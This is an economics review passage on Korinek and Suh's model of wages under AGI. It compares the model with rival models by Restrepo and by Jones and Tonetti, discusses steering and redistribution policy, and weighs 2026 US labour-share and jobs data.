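Redistributive payments may never come, or may come too late. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) study a gentler policy than slowing automation, in which governments steer innovation towards technologies that raise demand for labour. Steering does more good where safety nets work badly. Its benefits grow at first as technology devalues labour, but past a critical threshold they decline, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's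 *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek treats steering and redistribution as complements. Steering allows time to build new institutions, such as a "Seed Universal Income" that starts small and grows automatically with non-labour income.

The simulated slowdown supports a similar sequence. It reduces output only slightly at first, so a delay of a few years could allow time to prepare without much loss, but a permanent slowdown would eventually forgo nearly all output. The simulation assumes a single country whose government knows exactly what share of tasks machines can do. A real government would have to estimate that share, and it might find that the work had moved abroad. Dynan and colleagues point out that capital can also leave, so taxes on it raise less revenue and do more damage to growth unless countries coordinate.

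Another reason to slow down is that people may want work as well as income. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans about a future in which robots do almost every job better and more cheaply. About 67 per cent thought it would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. When asked how people should then get an income, 39 per cent chose a guaranteed public job and 31 per cent a universal monthly payment. But these attitudes may not be fixed. In a German study they also cite, long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, apparently because nobody expects pensioners to work.

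Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, prefer changing what AI does to changing how fast it spreads. They argue that firms underinvest in AI that extends human judgement and creates new tasks, and they consider nine policy directions, including tax reform and investment in health care and education. Korinek and Suh's model cannot represent this option, because its set of tasks is fixed and a government can only allow or delay their automation. The option's promise depends largely on whether machines would soon be able to do the new tasks too.

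If redistribution becomes the main policy, there is a good argument for Korinek's small, scalable payments. A basic income of $15,000 a year for every American would cost more than $5 trillion a year, which Dynan and colleagues equate to nearly all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. If the economy grew at 18 per cent a year, that bill would fall to less than a fifth of its original share of output within a decade. At ordinary growth rates it would remain very large, so a government that expected the AGI scenarios and got business as usual would have made a very expensive promise.

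Public ownership of capital, through a national fund or individual accounts, carries less of that risk because the payments rise and fall with capital income. Dynan and colleagues also think ownership would be harder to reverse than a tax, which could matter if people who lose their wages also lose political influence. The government would still have to borrow or raise taxes to buy the shares, which may be expensive by the time it decides to buy if investors already expect AGI.

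## How other economists, rival models and labour-market data answer the paper

The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted Korinek and Suh's abstract when the NBER version came out, with the question "The best paper on these topics so far?" By May 2026, EconPapers, an index of economics research, listed 15 citations of the paper. The index probably misses much of the paper's use in AI policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites it, as does *GATE* (2025), which presents a simulation model of AI automation.

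Later work often treats the paper as a set of possibilities rather than a forecast. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), for instance, cites it for scenarios in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse, and calls the whole literature's output paths "radically assumption-sensitive". The main rival models help identify which assumptions matter for wages. They come from a fairly small circle, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it may seem. Pascual Restrepo of Yale has sat on Anthropic's economic advisory council since May 2025, and Charles Jones of Stanford co-wrote the other two models discussed here, one with Korinek.

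### Wages tied to the cost of computing power

Restrepo helped to develop the earlier model in which new tasks keep people employed. But Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, lets machines learn to do all work, as Korinek and Suh do. The amount of any type of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is human labour, Q is computing power and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. Korinek and Suh in effect set α to 1 for every automated task. Restrepo lets it vary, and defines AGI as the point at which it is finite for all work, including physical work.

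Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, is essential to growth. If its quantity stayed fixed while the economy grew without limit, its value would also rise without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed without becoming ever more valuable. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality and, possibly, academic economics. In Korinek and Suh's model, every task is a bottleneck because tasks are complements.

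As computing power grows, machines take on all the bottleneck work, though people can still do some of it alongside them. A worker then earns the value of the computing power they save. If replacing an electrician for a day would use computing power that could otherwise produce $200 of output, the electrician earns $200 for the day. People may still do all the supplementary work, but it pays less than replacing them would cost, or firms would automate it. Wages therefore have a ceiling while output keeps growing, and the labour share tends to zero.

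That limit could be a long way off. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, based on a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, all the world's computers could match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Once machines do all bottleneck work, labour's share of income can't exceed people's share of total computing power, brains included. For eight billion people, that cap would fall below half only after computing capacity grew at least 80,000-fold. The cap would fall sooner if AI needed less computation than a brain to do the same work.

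Restrepo proves that total wages in this model never drop below their level in an economy with no computing power. If they did, workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce as before and earn more.

Restrepo's argument appears to contradict Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two papers measure wages from different starting points. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage starts at a level that already depends on a large stock of machines and falls back to its level without them. Workers who tried to recreate the starting economy in a separate zone would have to rent those machines at the new, higher return on capital. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if the economy needs scarce resources other than computing power and skill, but he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

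Wages can also fall during the transition in Restrepo's model. If the algorithms exist but firms must wait for enough computers, total wages rise smoothly. If computers are plentiful and algorithms arrive one at a time, pay for a skill drops suddenly when machines become able to do the last task that requires it, and total wages can also fall for a while. The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is an example of the second case, because firms automate tasks as soon as the technology allows, until labour is no longer scarce.

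### When some tasks resist automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that machines keep getting better at the tasks they already do, which Korinek and Suh leave out. This can reverse the result for the labour share. Suppose machines can never do 3 per cent of tasks. Because tasks are complements, spending on machine work shrinks as a share of income as that work becomes cheaper, and the labour share tends to 100 per cent. Korinek and Suh's formulas, by contrast, imply that reserving 5 per cent of tasks for people would eventually leave workers with about half of all income.

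Even with a labour share near 100 per cent, wages would not grow fast, because growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 per cent a year. If machines could do every task, capital's share would reach 100 per cent and growth would explode. So in both models capital receives the income at full automation, but their results just short of it differ sharply.

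Jones and Tonetti also expect the approach to full automation to be slow, because the tasks people still do hold back the rest. They suppose machines become infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. Output then rises by only about 18 per cent with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, their preferred value, and by 50 per cent with Korinek and Suh's 0.5. Growth reaches only about 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace, but incomes become infinite around 2060 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has.

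In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise expects large gains only after machines take over the vast majority of these "weak links". *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts this work with a model by Davidson and colleagues, including Korinek, in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

The historical evidence behind Jones and Tonetti's model is less solid than its precise numbers make it look. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks firms automated each year, a step they call "heroic". They conclude that machines in US private business have improved at individual tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The prediction of a rising labour share depends on machines improving faster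 than workers.

### Partial automation by 2030

The 2026 paper from the Anthropic Institute has a much shorter horizon. In its extreme scenario for 2030, Korinek and colleagues find that GDP is 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI, while the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Compared with a world without AI, wages are 11.5 per cent lower in cognitive occupations, 34 per cent higher in all other occupations and about 10 per cent higher on average.

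Automation is far from complete, so wages don't collapse. AI does 30 per cent of the work that people did before, all of it cognitive, or roughly half of what cognitive workers did in 2025. Builders and electricians become scarcer relative to everything else, so their pay rises.

The 2024 model gives a similar answer for this amount of automation. In the extreme scenario, AI does nine-tenths of its 30 per cent of human work without a worker, so it automates 27 per cent. Automating 27 per cent of the remaining human tasks in Korinek and Suh's starting economy lowers the wage by about 21 per cent if capital is fixed, but raises it by about 25 per cent if capital grows by 56 per cent, as in the extreme scenario. These wage changes are calculated from the 2024 paper's formulas. The two papers' results differ mainly because they consider different amounts of automation.

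Capital growth also largely determines the outcome in the 2026 model. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in its return, and they test other values. The last column of this table shows their GDP figures multiplied by the labour share.

| Growth in capital per 1% rise in its return | GDP | Average wage | Labour share | Total labour income |
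|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21% | −9% | 41% | −17% |
| 3% (main case) | +32% | +10% | 45% | about 0 |
| 6% | +37% | +18% | 47% | +7% |
| Unlimited | +43% | +30% | 49% | +17% |

All changes are relative to an economy without AI.

Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, emphasises the main case, in which labour receives a smaller share of a larger economy and earns almost exactly what it would have earned without AI. After extending the scenarios to ten years, Tabarrok finds that workers as a group need a net transfer only in the modest scenario, where AI adds little to output.

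That usefully corrects the idea that a falling labour share must make workers poorer. But the near-zero change depends on how readily capital grows, as the table shows, and it does not hold under full automation, when wages in Korinek and Suh's model stop growing with the economy.

Some workers would also suffer large losses that the total does not show. Korinek and colleagues estimate that restoring the income of cognitive occupations would take about 9 per cent of GDP, and say that transfers of this size in response to technological change have no precedent. Tabarrok considers this too pessimistic, because new workers can choose other occupations as older workers retire, and because governments can shift taxes from labour to consumption. When labour receives 45 per cent of income, each dollar of tax shifted saves workers about 55 cents. Tabarrok's historical precedents are less convincing.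 US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2020, and Britain's one-off compensation to slaveowners cost about 5 per cent. Both are smaller than the 9 per cent that cognitive workers would need for as long as their losses lasted.

### Objections and replies

ITIF's *Getting Korea's Narrative Right* calls full automation a "theoretical boundary case" and argues that regulation, organisations and the limits of the technology make real adoption gradual and uneven. ITIF directs this at Korean commentary on Restrepo's model, but it applies equally to Korinek and Suh, whose strongest result also concerns full automation. But wages can also collapse before full automation in their model, and gradual automation is one of their own scenarios. The disagreement is therefore over which scenario is likely, which can't be settled with the model.

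ITIF also points out that automation has never reduced the total number of jobs. That history is relevant to the next few years, but it is weaker evidence about full automation, because there have always been many tasks that machines could not do.

Another objection, with some historical support, is that new tasks could keep wages up. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but made up for only about half of it from 1987 to 2017. Their extreme scenario assumes no new tasks. Past rates may be a poor guide to an economy with AGI, where machines could do the new tasks too.

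A related objection relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two countries gain from trade even when one is better at everything. By this logic, people could specialise in whatever AI does relatively badly. Restrepo replies that this specialisation would not last if computing power kept growing and the number of people did not. If people alone did some of the bottleneck work, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else expanded. The shortage would become so costly that firms would use machines for that work too. People could still find work, but competition with machines would set their pay.

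Some customers may prefer a person however good the machine is. Restrepo answers that enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch, and asks whether parents would deny a sick child better medical care because it lacked that touch. This is persuasive for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well, but less so for live music or religion, where the person is part of what people value.

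As with reserved jobs, such tastes raise wages greatly only where the work is essential to the economy. They also wouldn't necessarily prevent a boom in output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that even large areas of human-only work would still allow massive temporary gains.

The objection that Korinek and Suh leave out unemployment and adjustment costs is correct, and the 2026 model suggests how much this matters. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive wages adjust immediately, they end up 42 per cent below their path without AI, and 2.6 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If wages adjust very slowly, they end up about 3 per cent above that path, but 24 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. The 2024 paper therefore probably overstates how fast pay would fall.

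### Wages, jobs and the labour share in 2026

Workers' share of US business income reached a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Another official measure, which leaves out the income of the self-employed, put pay and benefits at 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the first year since 1929 in which less than half of income goes to workers.

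Most of the decline in the US labour share came before modern AI. The Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said in a speech that the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). A chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows that it has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. A falling labour share does not distinguish Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios from their business-as-usual scenario, in which it also falls.

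Recent figures for jobs and pay are hard to interpret too. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that US unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent in November 2026, partly because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000, and PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) also describes wage growth as weak. Hourly pay rose by 3 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, so real pay fell slightly. Automation without enough new capital would lower real pay in the 2024 model, but an ordinary burst of inflation would also lower it. One economist whom Rainey quotes called the jobs report "awesomely strong", because a shrinking labour force left employers few people to hire.

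Comparing occupations should give a clearer answer because it removes changes that affect all workers. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the 2026 paper, found in July that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs involve many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, contrasts this with chief executive Dario Amodei's 2025 warning that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. McCrory's finding is evidence against large job losses so far, but AI could also affect exposed workers' pay. Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed.

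They also give a reason why the effects are still hard to see. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14 per cent of the economy's tasks, and that workers or firms used it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks, which is only 1.4 per cent of all work. Their three scenarios all start from this point and diverge mostly after 2027, so current data can't rule out any of them.

Relative pay may be one of the more useful things to watch. By 2030, the ratio of wages in other occupations to wages in cognitive ones is less than 1 per cent above its path without AI in the modest scenario, but about 50 per cent above it in the extreme one. Even several years of such data would not show what happens to wages in the longer run, because in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario wages also rise at first, and labour stays scarce for more than 14 years.
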